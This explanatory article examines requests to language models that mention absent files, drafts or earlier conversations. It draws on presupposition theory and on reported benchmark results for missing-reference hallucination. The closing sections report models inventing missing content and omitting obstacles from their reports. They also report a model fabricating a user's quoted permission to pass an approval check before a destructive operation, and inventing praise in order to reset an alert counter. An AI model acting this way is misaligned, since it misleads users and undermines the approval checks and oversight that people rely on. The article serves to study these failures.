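# Requests to language models that refer to conversations, files or drafts that do not exist

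## What does a request take for granted when it mentions an earlier chat, a file or a draft?

In a missing-reference request, a user asks a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to text) to work with something it does not have, like a file that never arrived or a conversation that never took place. Users often refer to files, drafts and earlier chats, and the model usually has them. When it does not, some replies point out that the material is missing, and others contain made-up material in its place.

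Suppose a user opens a new chat, attaches nothing, and types, "Summarize the attached report and update the plan we agreed." One model might answer that the report shows revenue up 12% on strong demand in the northern region, so the second phase of the plan should start in March instead of May. Another might answer that it sees no attachment or earlier plan in this chat, and ask the user to send both. The first answer looks more helpful, but all of it is made up. A user who has read the report will notice, but one who wanted the summary to avoid reading it may not.

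A phrase's referent is the thing it points to. In this chat, neither "the attached report" nor "the plan we agreed" has a referent available to the model. Invention means making up the report's contents and presenting them as real. Flagging means telling the user that the referent is missing, with or without an offer of other help.

### How the report got into the sentence

When a user mentions "the attached report" in a request, they take for granted that a report is attached, and the main point of the sentence is what they want done. Philosophers and linguists call this presupposition. If the user had written "I have attached a report", they would have been making a claim, which a reader who found it false could simply dispute.

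Certain words and constructions signal that a speaker is taking something for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many of them, and they are common in requests to language models. A definite description such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that exactly one such person exists. "The attached report" likewise presupposes exactly one attached report, so the presupposition fails when there is none and, less seriously, when there are two. "Stop" and "continue" presuppose that something was already going on, so "continue the story" presupposes that a story has already been started.

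The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question, and check what is still taken for granted. In the encyclopedia's example, anyone who accepts "It's the knave that stole the tarts" also accepts that there is a knave and that he did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presuppose that there is a knave, but no longer imply that he did something illegal. In the same way, "Don't summarize the attached report" is no longer a request for a summary, but it still presupposes that a report is attached. So does "Have you read the attached report?" "If the attached report is too long, skip the appendix" presupposes both the report and an appendix.

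A presupposition is awkward to reject while answering the question that contains it. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is either true or false. Answering "yes" or "no" to "Does the attached report cover 2025?" therefore grants that a report exists. Bertrand Russell instead held that "The King of France is bald" is false, because it contains the false claim that France has a king. If no report is attached, a strict Russellian could correctly answer "no" to the question about 2025, but the user would still believe in the report. On either analysis, a useful reply has to say that no report is attached.

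Users could avoid these presuppositions by making the doubtful part a condition. "If I attached a report, summarize it" does not presuppose a report, just as "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not presuppose a knave. Hardly anyone writes this way, because people who mention an attachment are normally sure they attached it.

That certainty is the user's, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in the 1970s that the study of presupposition should start with speakers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, a sentence presupposes whatever its speaker would ordinarily expect to be in the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept. Speakers can be wrong about the common ground, as the user with the missing report is twice in one sentence.

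Listeners forgive most such errors without noticing them. The linguist Lauri Karttunen wrote in 1974 that when the context does not supply what a sentence presupposes, the listener is "entitled and expected to extend it as required." David Lewis later named this accommodation. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the station, a listener who had never heard of a sister assumes she has one. Some presuppositions are hard to accommodate, and even where accommodation works, it adds very little. Accommodating "the attached report" would mean accepting that a report exists, but the 12% and the northern region would still have to be invented.

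### What a model can read when it replies

Whether a file, draft or earlier chat is missing depends on what is in the model's context window. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text on which Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and others have 200,000. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so lack of room is seldom the reason a report is missing.

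Several kinds of material share this space:

- the system prompt, which holds the instructions that the developer of an application gives the model, usually out of the user's sight;
- every message in the current conversation, the model's own replies among them;
- images and documents, which the application converts into text or image input;
- descriptions of any tools the model can use, and the results those tools return;
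- stored memories, in products that have them.

The file name and paperclip icon on the user's screen show that the user attached a file or tried to, but the model receives only what the application passes on.

Memories reach the model as text in its context, like the rest of its input. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, describes someone who states a preference on a Tuesday, which Claude records in a note. When the person starts a new conversation on Thursday, the software inserts the note before their first message. A new chat can therefore contain a good deal of text that the user did not type.

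Whatever else a model can draw on comes from training, which helps with questions about Einstein but not with a report that somebody finished this morning.

By default, nothing else carries over from earlier sessions. Anthropic's documentation describes its Messages API, the interface through which other programs send requests to Claude, as stateless, meaning that the program has to send the full conversation with every request. The model seems to remember what was said earlier in a chat because it receives the earlier messages again each time. With the user's tenth message, it also receives the previous nine and its answers to them. When the user opens a new chat, the application sends none of that. In an option still in beta, the API keeps the conversation and the program sends only new messages, but according to Anthropic such a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

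For the model, "the plan we agreed" refers either to text in the current input or to nothing. That text may not be an accurate record of what was said. Developers can write earlier "assistant" messages themselves and send them as part of the conversation, so a transcript can contain an agreement the model never made. It can also omit an agreement the model did make.

If a request mentions a report that isn't in the context window, a model that can search the user's folders might find it before replying. Without such a tool, the model has only the context window and its training to draw on.

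### What is missing, and how it went missing

Missing-reference requests differ in what they lack.

| What is missing | Example of a request | What the model finds in its input |
|---|---|---|
| A named attachment | "Summarize the attached report." | The request, and no document or image |
| The contents of a template slot | "Translate this letter into French: {customer_letter}" | The placeholder where the letter should be |
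| An earlier conversation | "Carry on from where we stopped yesterday." | A first message with no conversation before it |
| The user's own draft | "Make my second draft shorter." | An instruction about length, and no draft |
| The model's own earlier answer | "Expand the third point of your last answer." | No earlier answer, or one with only two points |

Most of these kinds also appear in a test that Anthropic built. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety and abilities report released with the models in June, describes 500 prompts that refer to something absent. Its examples are an unfilled template slot, an attachment named but not included, and a previous conversation or earlier turns that do not exist. By Anthropic's standard, the honest reply is to ask for the missing piece. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing material on 82% of the prompts.

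The user's own draft deserves a separate row, although Anthropic's examples do not single it out. A draft normally exists somewhere and its author can paste it in, which is impossible for a conversation that never happened. With a template slot, often no person wrote the sentence as it stands, because a program should have replaced the placeholder with a letter and failed to. The placeholder stays visible in the request, whereas a forgotten attachment leaves no such mark.

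Each kind of gap can arise in several ways. Probably the most common is that the user forgot to upload the file. An upload can also fail because the file is too large or the application cannot read its format, and a user who saw the file's name appear on the screen has good reason to think it went through. Someone with two chats open may type into the wrong one, in which case the plan they mention is in the other chat.

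A request may also refer to an earlier part of the same conversation that the model can no longer see. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones. In a long session, the software may instead replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. In both cases, the user can still scroll up and read the original messages.

A request can also rest on a plain mistake. The user may have agreed the plan with a colleague or a different chatbot, or meant to agree one and never did. Other requests are tests from people who know there is no file. A tester only pretends to presuppose that a report exists, but the request can have the same wording as one from a user who forgot to attach a report.

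The model can rarely tell these causes apart, because in each case it receives a request that mentions a report, but no report. The reply "I don't see an attachment" is accurate whatever went wrong, while "You didn't attach anything" is a guess about what the user did and is wrong if the upload failed.

### Premises about the world and premises about the record

"Summarize the attached report", sent when no report is attached, resembles the question "Why did Einstein fail maths?" Both take something false for granted and ask for help with what follows from it. Einstein was good at mathematics at school, and the story that he failed is a myth. To catch that error, a model needs to have learned the facts in training, and the myth is widespread enough that the training text presumably contains both versions. It can detect a missing report from its input alone, without knowing anything about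 companies or revenue.

The check is less conclusive when the product has a memory feature or some of the history has been lost. With a memory feature, a user who writes "as we discussed" in a new chat may be right, even though the chat is empty. After compaction, a summary may record that the user and the model agreed on a plan but leave out the plan itself. In both cases, the model can't conclude that the conversation never happened just because the material is missing from its context window.

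Anthropic's June system card similarly distinguishes two kinds of error. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as giving a wrong date, making up a citation, or failing to notice that a question rests on a false premise, as in the Einstein question. Anthropic calls this a problem of knowledge calibration, meaning that the model should answer when it is confident that it knows and decline when it is not. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own situation, such as responding to an attachment that nobody provided, acting as though it had a tool that it lacks, or pretending to be human.

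Anthropic calls the situational family a self-awareness problem. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the clearest reasoning and calls the same family "input hallucinations". The issue is whether Claude correctly understands its own capabilities and context, which is separate from whether its statements about the world are true.

"Self-awareness" is too strong a term for noticing that an input contains no file. It fits better when the model must be right about its own setup, such as whether this product gives it notes from earlier chats. The family also groups different kinds of error. A model that claims to be human may be following an operator's instruction to stay in character, whereas nobody instructs a model to make up a report. And because the division sorts errors by subject, it doesn't show whether they share a cause. Anthropic itself links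 the two families when it discusses Mythos 5. It says the model's tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline led to more correct answers on knowledge questions, but also to invented answers where the context was missing.

Anthropic asks a model about each fictitious concept twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a way that presupposes it ("How is X usually applied?"). It counts the model as honest only if the model rejects the premise both times. Anthropic describes this method only for premises about the world, but it would carry over well to missing files. The equivalent pair would be "Did I attach a report?" and "Summarize the attached report." A model that answers no to the first and then produces a summary for the second has shown that it could tell the report was missing.

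The terms have kept changing. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used "input hallucination" to mean inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's past messages. That definition includes misquoting a file the model really has, but excludes pretending to be human. A score under the September definition therefore cannot be used in place of a score on the 500 missing-reference prompts.

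## Why can a listener grant "my sister" but not "the attached file"?

Speakers seldom say anything that is unacceptable for lack of a presupposition. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained that the missing presupposition usually comes into existence as soon as somebody says a sentence that needs it. Roughly, his rule of accommodation applies when someone says something at time *t* that is acceptable only if the parties presuppose *P*, and they did not presuppose *P* just before *t*. Other things being equal and within certain limits, they then presuppose *P* from *t* on. A listener can stop this by objecting, for example by answering a mention of the king of France with "But France has three kings!"

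Lewis admitted he had not stated the rule very well, and he did not specify its limits. Those limits apply to a request about a missing file.

### How the sister gets in

In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) worked through the standard example step by step. Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting and explains, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob did not know that Alice had a sister. In the simplest version of Stalnaker's account, a proposition is in the common ground if Alice and Bob both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and so on without end. The proposition that Alice has a sister is therefore not in the common ground before she speaks.

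Alice's remark is what Stalnaker calls a manifest event. As with a power cut in a room they share, Alice and Bob both notice it, and each knows that the other did. Both also know that people say "my sister" only when they take it for granted that they have one. So it becomes common belief that Alice takes it to be common belief that she has a sister. Bob could still doubt that she does, so the argument also needs him to believe her. He has good reason to, because they both assume that Alice knows whether she has a sister. That she has one is then common ground by the time Bob considers the rest of what she said.

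In Stalnaker's example, Bob can easily grant that the speaker has a sister. He can reply that she could take a bus, since the meeting is important, without knowing her name, age or flight number.

*What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) describes two circumstances in which listeners accept a presupposition without objecting. Either they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or the point is irrelevant to their concerns and they would rather keep the conversation moving. Both apply to Alice's sister, but neither applies well to the attached report. The user knows whether they wrote a report, but the model's own input is better evidence of whether it reached the model. The report is also central to the conversation when the user has asked for a summary of it.

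"The plan we agreed" is even odder. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines someone saying, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." A listener can answer, "hey, I didn't know you had a guru", and the conversation carries on, because people can have gurus without telling their friends. "I didn't know we had agreed a plan" sounds more like a protest, because both parties to an agreement should already know about it unless one has forgotten.

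### Facts that talk cannot change

Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are correct. A batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In a conversation, however, the "score", which includes what the parties presuppose, tends to shift so that whatever somebody says counts as correct play.

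What a listener can grant depends on what the sentence needs. In another of Lewis's examples, two people are planning to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." Unless someone suggests mopeds instead, the plan now includes a getaway car. The side gate is probably something they presuppose about the building, and if the building doesn't have one, talking about it won't create it. A user and a model drafting a plan together can also add to it by talking as though the new part belonged. But if they didn't agree on that part yesterday, talking as though they did won't change that.

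Von Fintel quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason, who observes that acting as if a tire were not flat won't repair it, but someone who acts as the leader of a group looking for dinner may become its leader if the others let her. Von Fintel concludes that accommodation fails when a presupposition concerns facts that people can't bring about by changing their minds. Following David Beaver and Henk Zeevat, he counts the actual history of the conversation among those facts.

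In his example of the limit, a speaker tells strangers that his opinion deserves a hearing "since we all know that I have a daughter". The strangers can start believing in the daughter at once, but that doesn't help, because the sentence requires that they already knew. "As we discussed" has the same problem. Accepting every conclusion the discussion supposedly reached wouldn't make the discussion have happened. The same is true of a file in a model's context window, since accepting that a report is there adds no text to the input.

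### Who else is having dinner?

The word "too" resists accommodation for a related reason, as the philosopher Saul Kripke found with the example "Sam is having dinner in New York tonight, too", with the stress on "Sam". Earlier accounts held that the sentence presupposes only that somebody other than Sam is having dinner in New York. As Thomas explains in *A note on the analysis of too as a discourse marker*, Kripke thought this far too weak. Everyone knows that millions of people have dinner in New York every night, so the presupposition would always hold, yet the sentence is baffling without context. Kripke, whose paper circulated in 1990 and was published in 2009, concluded that "too" refers back to a particular diner whom the listener can already identify.

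The linguist Irene Heim explained why a listener cannot simply supply the missing presupposition. "John went to Harvard too" could presuppose that Mary went there, or Bill, or many other people. If nobody else is under discussion, the listener cannot tell which presupposition to accept. Similarly, a listener who hears "the attached report" may readily grant that the user has a report somewhere, but the request concerns a particular report, and granting that it exists does not help the listener find it.

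Van der Sandt (1992), in *Presupposition Projection as Anaphora Resolution*, extended the comparison with pronouns to presupposition in general. In anaphora, an expression such as "it" gets its reference from something else in the discourse, its antecedent. "There was a storm. It was fierce" works, but not with the sentences reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example for presupposition: "Fred left. Mary knows that Fred left" is fine, but it also goes wrong in reverse. On van der Sandt's account, a listener who hears a presupposition first looks for an antecedent. If the search fails, the listener may create one from the phrase itself, provided that its words give enough information, as "my sister" does but "she" does not.

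This account has met several objections. Some phrases with plenty of content are still hard to introduce without prior mention, such as the encyclopedia's example "the lonely carpenter". It is also unclear why thin content should be an obstacle. The encyclopedia suggests that the listener needs to be able to link the new item to something already given, and that richer phrases only make such a link more likely. "My sister" is linked to the speaker. "The attached report" is linked to the message it came with, but the listener can check that message and will find no report.

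Zeevat raised a different objection, to treating "too" as a kind of pronoun. Suppose somebody mentions that a man is walking in the park and then adds, "John will have dinner in New York, too." The man is available as an antecedent, so listeners could assume that he is dining in New York, but they don't. Yet if the second sentence is "Some children were playing with his dog", they readily assume that he has a dog. Zeevat concluded that "too" marks a relation between two statements and carries no presupposition. Thomas replies that this explains the word's resistance to such assumptions no better than Kripke's account did. The dispute makes little difference to missing files, because both sides accept that "too" needs suitable earlier material.

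The step in which the listener creates an antecedent matters more. If a listener creates one for "the attached report", the new entry records only that a report exists and is attached, which the request already stated.

### What entitles a speaker to say "the"

Users who write "the attached file" normally have evidence that the other party can find it. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall studied such evidence in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981). If mutual knowledge means that I know that you know that I know, without end, nobody could check every level before asking for the salt. Clark and Marshall proposed that people instead look for a situation that justifies all the levels at once. The thing may be physically present to both people, it may have come up in their earlier talk, or both may belong to a community whose members all know of it.

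| Phrase | Physical presence | Earlier talk | Shared community |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the attached file" | The usual ground. The user sees an icon, which shows nothing about what the model received | Works if the file's text came earlier in the same chat | Works for the Gettysburg Address, not for a private report |
| "as we discussed" | Works only if a record of the discussion is in the input | The usual ground. In a new chat the user may remember talk that the model cannot see | Supplies common opinions on the subject, but no particular discussion |
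| "my earlier draft" | The draft may be open on the user's screen, out of the model's sight | Works if the user pasted it or the model wrote it in this chat | Works only if the draft is public |

When two people sit at a table, each can usually tell whether the other can see the salt. A user can't see the model's input, so they can have every reason to think a file was attached even when the model didn't receive one.

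The Gettysburg Address is an exception. If a user asks for a summary of "the attached Gettysburg Address" but attaches nothing, a model can summarize the speech accurately because it learned the text in training. The model still should not imply that it has read the user's copy, which might have been an annotated edition or a student's transcription with errors.

### Accepting that a report exists, and knowing what it says

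A listener can accept that a file exists without learning what it contains. Lewis describes a similar problem in his example of a master who controls a slave by saying what is permissible. Suppose the master says that some of a group of actions are permissible, when until then none were. By accommodation, some of them now are. "Some – but which ones?" Lewis asks. His rule guarantees that some change makes the master's statement true, but it doesn't determine which actions become permissible.

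Whether a listener needs the file's contents depends on the task. "Write a two-line email to go with the attached report" and "Summarize the attached report" both mention a report, but a listener can do the first without opening it. "Please find the report attached" is a good enough email whether profits rose or fell. If a reply could be right no matter what the missing item contains, accepting that the item exists is enough, much as it was for Bob and the sister. It isn't enough for summarizing a report or shortening a draft, because the right reply depends on the text.

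"Use our usual format" is harder to classify. If no earlier document is in view, the listener can accept that there is a usual format but doesn't know what it looks like. They could still produce something serviceable with headings and short paragraphs. In some trades, convention determines most of the format; screenplays, for instance, look much the same whoever commissions them. A wrong guess is also easy to spot, since the user knows the format. The user can't spot an invented revenue figure this way, because a false 12% looks exactly like a true one. So a guess at the format is fairly harmless, as long as the listener doesn't present the result as the usual one.

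Listeners also add details when they accommodate, so the distinction between the two cases is not perfectly sharp. Heim's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is "John read a book about Schubert and wrote to the author." A listener infers that there is an author and that this author wrote the book John read. Bob may likewise picture Alice's sister as an adult with a suitcase. These additions are based on what is typical, and Bob can stop assuming there is a suitcase without having misled anyone. A model can also build a summary from typical details, such as rising revenue and a strong region. Each detail might be likely for company reports in general, but the summary could still be false of the report the user meant.

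The fuller version of Stalnaker's account lets a listener play along, because it replaces belief with acceptance. Parties can treat something as true for the purpose of the conversation even if they know it is false, provided that each knows the others are doing so. If a user writes, "Pretend I attached a report from a shoe company and summarize it", an invented summary misleads nobody. In the ordinary case, only the model would be pretending. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and he notes that a defect can go unnoticed. An invented summary makes the defect harder to notice, because the user will naturally take the summary as a sign that the file arrived.

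Readers of fiction accept unsupported references all the time. The narrator of *Wuthering Heights* begins by saying he is just back from visiting his landlord, of whom no reader has heard. Abrusán (2020), in *Presuppositions*, proposes a game of rewriting that sentence without its presuppositions. Von Fintel observes that even Kripke's sentence about dinner in New York would be unremarkable as the opening of a novel. He compares the reader to someone who joins a conversation already in progress and can ask what has happened so far or piece it together from what comes next. A novelist will supply what comes next, whereas a user who writes "continue as we discussed" is waiting for the model to do so.

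### What people do with things that were never there

Experiments show that a definite article can lead people to report things they never saw. In *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a collision involving several cars. The students then filled in a questionnaire with six key questions, three about things that had appeared in the film and three about things that had not. These questions used "a" for half the students ("Did you see a broken headlight?") and "the" for the other half ("Did you see the broken headlight?"). When the item had not been in the film, 15% of answers to the "the" questions were yes, compared with 7% for "a". Students who read "the" were also less likely to answer "I don't know".

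Using "the" roughly doubled the rate of false reports, though most answers were still not a false yes. The students were also in a weaker position than a model with a missing file, because they had seen a real collision, in which a headlight might well have broken, and could not watch the film again before answering. They only had to answer yes or no, without describing the headlight.

Reading studies test people earlier, while they are still taking in the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sonja Tiemann and colleagues (2011) found that words that trigger presuppositions take more effort to process than words that do not. In *Accommodating Presuppositions Is Inappropriate in Implausible Contexts* (2016), Raj Singh and colleagues had people read sentences bit by bit and indicate when a sentence stopped making sense. One experiment used "the" and another used "too".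 Readers found the sentences less sensible than versions without the presupposition when the presupposed information was implausible, but not when it was plausible. The result for "too" suggests that its presupposition is easier to accommodate than Kripke's example implies, at least when the context makes the missing information easy to guess.

People attach reports to messages every day, so "Summarize the attached report" sounds sensible whether or not a report came with it. A reader who relies on plausibility will therefore not notice that the file is missing unless they look for it.

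Participants in these experiments never had to look for anything or produce the contents of what was missing. A reader could accept "too", for example, without naming the other diner. The studies therefore support the idea that people often accept a reference without checking it, but they don't measure how often people would summarize a document they had never received. An office worker who gets an email without its attachment would probably ask for it, if only because they would have to open the file to start work.

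## How often do models invent a missing file, text or conversation?

Anthropic's missing-reference test measures how often a model asks for what is missing. Claude Mythos 5 scored 82%, which means it made something up on about 90 of the 500 prompts. In the same June card, Anthropic also reported scores for three earlier models and results from a companion set of 500 prompts that call for tools the model does not have.

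| Model | Missing references: replies without invention | Unavailable tools: replies without invention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |

Prompts in the companion set involve tasks such as running code, opening a file or searching a database. The model has no tools for these tasks, and nobody has told it that it does. It fails if it invents a tool's output and leads the user to believe the tool ran.

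Requests in the two sets can look alike, such as "Read sales.csv and give me the total" and "Give me the total from the attached sales file." In the first case, the file may be on the user's computer, where the model can't open it, so a good reply might offer a command for the user to run. In the second, the user has to send the file.

A good score on one set does not guarantee a good score on the other. Opus 4.8 did best of the four on tools and third best on references, while Mythos Preview did best on references and worst on tools.

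The top three scores on missing references in the table are too close to rank with confidence. If the 500 prompts were a random sample, a score of 92% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. Mythos 5 scored nine points below the lowest of these three, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

That result is surprising because Mythos 5 was the newest of the four models and knew more. On two of Anthropic's tests of factual knowledge, it had a higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones) than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic calls the missing-reference set the only honesty evaluation in that part of the card where Mythos 5 scored below both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but by Anthropic's own figures it also scored below both on tools, by a smaller margin.

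### A chart with the wrong caption

Anthropic had already run both sets for its April card on Mythos Preview. It said in the text that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings, but gave no percentages. A reader who looked only at the accompanying chart could conclude the opposite, because Anthropic captioned it "Hallucination rate" and Mythos Preview had the tallest bar in each half.

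*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, follows the card's text in treating the bars as the share of replies without invention. On that reading, Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on missing references, and the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.8%.

The June card confirms this reading. In it, Anthropic labels the measure "non-hallucination rate" and gives Mythos Preview 94% on references and 85% on tools, which match the web summary's 93.8% and 84.8% after rounding. The April caption was therefore wrong, and Mythos Preview invented content on about 6% of the missing-reference prompts, not the 94% that the caption implied. The April chart for questions with false premises has the same error, since it labels what are evidently honesty scores "Dishonesty rate".

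The models did not improve steadily. Sonnet 4.6 invented the missing material on about 19% of the prompts and Mythos Preview on 6%. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed within three points of Mythos Preview, but the rate rose to 18% with Mythos 5.

### Prompts chosen because one model failed them

The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 should be considered separately because Anthropic kept prompts on which that model had hallucinated. It did this to build a difficult test for future models.

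Testing models only on prompts where one of them failed makes that model look worse than the others, even if it is no worse. Suppose two models each invent missing material on 10% of 5,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A tester keeps the 500 prompts on which the first model failed and runs both models on them again. The first will fail on most of them and the second on only about 50, even though both failed equally often on the original 5,000.

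The two cards differ on which prompts Anthropic filtered. In the April card, Anthropic applied the warning to "these figures", meaning the results for both sets. In the June card, Anthropic applied it to "this test set" while describing the unavailable-tool set, before discussing missing references. This suggests that Anthropic filtered only the tool prompts.

The tool scores are consistent with filtering. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Opus 4.6 avoided invention on only 26.0% of the tool prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 61.8%. Opus 4.5 scored 35.1%, perhaps because it shared some of its successor's weaknesses. It may also have been bad at handling missing tools, since Anthropic says that earlier models frequently wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had responded. For missing references, the web summary's figures imply only that Opus 4.6 scored at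 most 80.8%, which would be unremarkable with or without filtering.

So Opus 4.6 isn't a reliable baseline for progress on either set. Comparisons between the later models are more reliable because Anthropic did not select prompts based on those models' failures. But if the missing-reference prompts did go through the filter, they are harder than a random sample of such requests, and the 6% and 18% are probably too high for ordinary requests.

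### One article removed

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested a subtler case, in which most of the material is present but one piece is missing. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) studied what they call intent hallucination, in which a model leaves out part of a request or responds to a part that it invented. In their opening example, the prompt asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize an article but didn't include one, and GPT-4o produced a summary anyway. The summary was factually accurate, so checking its claims against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the problem.

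Their benchmark, FaithQA, contains 20,068 requests, and in 15,068 of them the researchers removed something the model needed. One task provides a question, an article and a response, and asks how well the response answers the question in light of the article. The researchers removed one of the three at random. Two other tasks call for three articles, but one is missing. In one task, the model has to explain how the articles relate (for instance, how the first contradicts the second but supports the third). In the other, it has to summarize and compare them. A model should detect that something is missing, then ask about it or decline the task.

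Hao and colleagues tested seven 2024 models on 150 randomly chosen questions per category. The table shows the share of replies that earned a perfect score.

| Model | Judging a response | Relating three articles | Summarizing three articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 15% | 9% |
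| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 22% | 11% |

These figures are very poor, but they don't measure how often models invent the missing article. GPT-4o scores each reply by splitting the request into requirements, weighting them by importance and judging whether the reply meets each one. The score, out of ten, is the weighted share of requirements met. GPT-4o's own summaries averaged 7.6, although only 6% were perfect. A reply can lose its perfect score by inventing the missing article or by mishandling one of the two that are present.

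The scoring may also be poorly suited to these tasks. The formula gives a reply credit for carrying out the request, but when the article is missing, the right reply is to decline. The researchers' scores agreed fairly closely with human judgments of 1,000 replies, but all 1,000 came from the benchmark's other half, which consists of factual questions and creative writing with nothing missing. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well GPT-4o grades a reply that declines to summarize.

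Mistral 7B's results add to the doubt. The model, one of the smallest in the study, had the most perfect replies on both three-article tasks but the lowest average score on all three tasks. This pattern could arise if the model often declined the request and did badly whenever it attempted it, or if the grader was erratic.

When asked to judge how well a response answered a question, models often assessed how well it summarized the article instead of pointing out that the question was missing. A model can assess a summary without seeing any question. This substitution can be harder to spot than a made-up report, because the reply looks like an evaluation and may discuss only material that is in the prompt.

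In the task about relations between articles, Hao and colleagues found that models sometimes invented the missing article. A model either treated the invented article as real, which the researchers call pure hallucination, or said it was hypothetical before using it, which they call intentional invention. They don't report how often each occurred, and they regard both as continuing with the task against the user's instructions.

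The difference matters a lot to users. Someone who reads "Since Article 1 is missing, I'll assume it argues for higher tariffs" knows what to send and which conclusions to ignore. A reply like this doesn't count as invention under the definition used so far, because the model never presents the article as something it received. It is closer to pointing out that the article is missing and adding an example the user didn't request. It could still mislead readers if the user copies the conclusion into another document without the warning.

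A request can also refer to something that was never in the material. Suppose a call centre uses a model to record the purpose of every call, and one transcript contains only a voicemail greeting and a beep. A model that writes "Customer called about a billing error" has invented the purpose, just as it might invent the contents of a missing report. A check for missing files wouldn't catch this, because the transcript arrived intact. The model has to detect that the transcript contains no conversation from which to identify a purpose.

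### A missing file that goes unmentioned

A model can also make nothing up but still fail to tell the user that something is missing. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file.

Omission and invention both leave the user unaware that something is missing, but invention is harder to notice. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to redesign a web page and update its prices from a file that isn't in the folder. Making up new prices would be invention. It would be omission if the agent finished the redesign, left the old prices in place and reported only on the redesign, even though everything in its report may be true. A user who looks at the prices will see that the old ones haven't changed, whereas invented prices would look like the requested update.

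A model can improve on input hallucination without improving on important omissions, which are failures to mention facts the user would clearly care about, or the reverse. Anthropic scores the two separately in its automated audits, in which one model plays users and tools across a wide range of scenarios and a second model rates the behaviour of the model under study. In July, Anthropic found large gains for Claude Opus 5 on important omissions, but its score for input hallucination got slightly worse, though within the expected noise. The pattern had roughly reversed by September, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models and listed no comparable gain on omissions.

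The audits can't replace the 500-prompt test. They define input hallucination more broadly, and the judge scored almost every transcript for it, including those in which nothing was missing. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations on each model and warned that the resulting scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5.1's improvement therefore can't be converted into a figure comparable to Mythos 5's 82%.

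Anthropic did not keep the missing-reference test as a regular item in its model cards. The honesty sections of the cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no separate entry for it. The June scores also describe models that are no longer the most advanced. In November, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as the most powerful model in the world.

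### From 500 prompts to ordinary use

Mythos 5's 18% invention rate applies only to requests that lacked something. In ordinary use, most requests that mention a file come with the file, and many mention no file at all. The rate of invention across all requests is the share with missing material multiplied by the model's invention rate on those requests. If one request in a thousand lacked its material, a model with an 18% rate would invent it about 180 times per million requests. At one in 100,000, it would do so about twice. Both shares are hypothetical. Anthropic's test and FaithQA both start from requests with something missing, so they don't measure how often people send such requests.

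Anthropic monitors real use inside the company, where the rates it reports look very low by comparison. In September, it described cases from this traffic (which also includes test transcripts) in which Claude Fable 5.1 made up messages from people. In one, the software required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving permission. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had also made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

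Anthropic put the first case in a group of behaviours seen in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the second in a group seen in less than 0.001%. These figures are compatible with 18% because they count all monitored completions, most of which presumably responded to requests with nothing missing. The cases also differ from missing-reference requests in that the model itself introduced the nonexistent message, when nobody had mentioned an earlier approval or a compliment.

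Anthropic used automated tools to review summaries of about one and a half million training episodes for Opus 5. The recurring problems it found included some instances in which the model made up missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing. Anthropic did not say how many there were, and training tasks are a poor sample of what users ask for.

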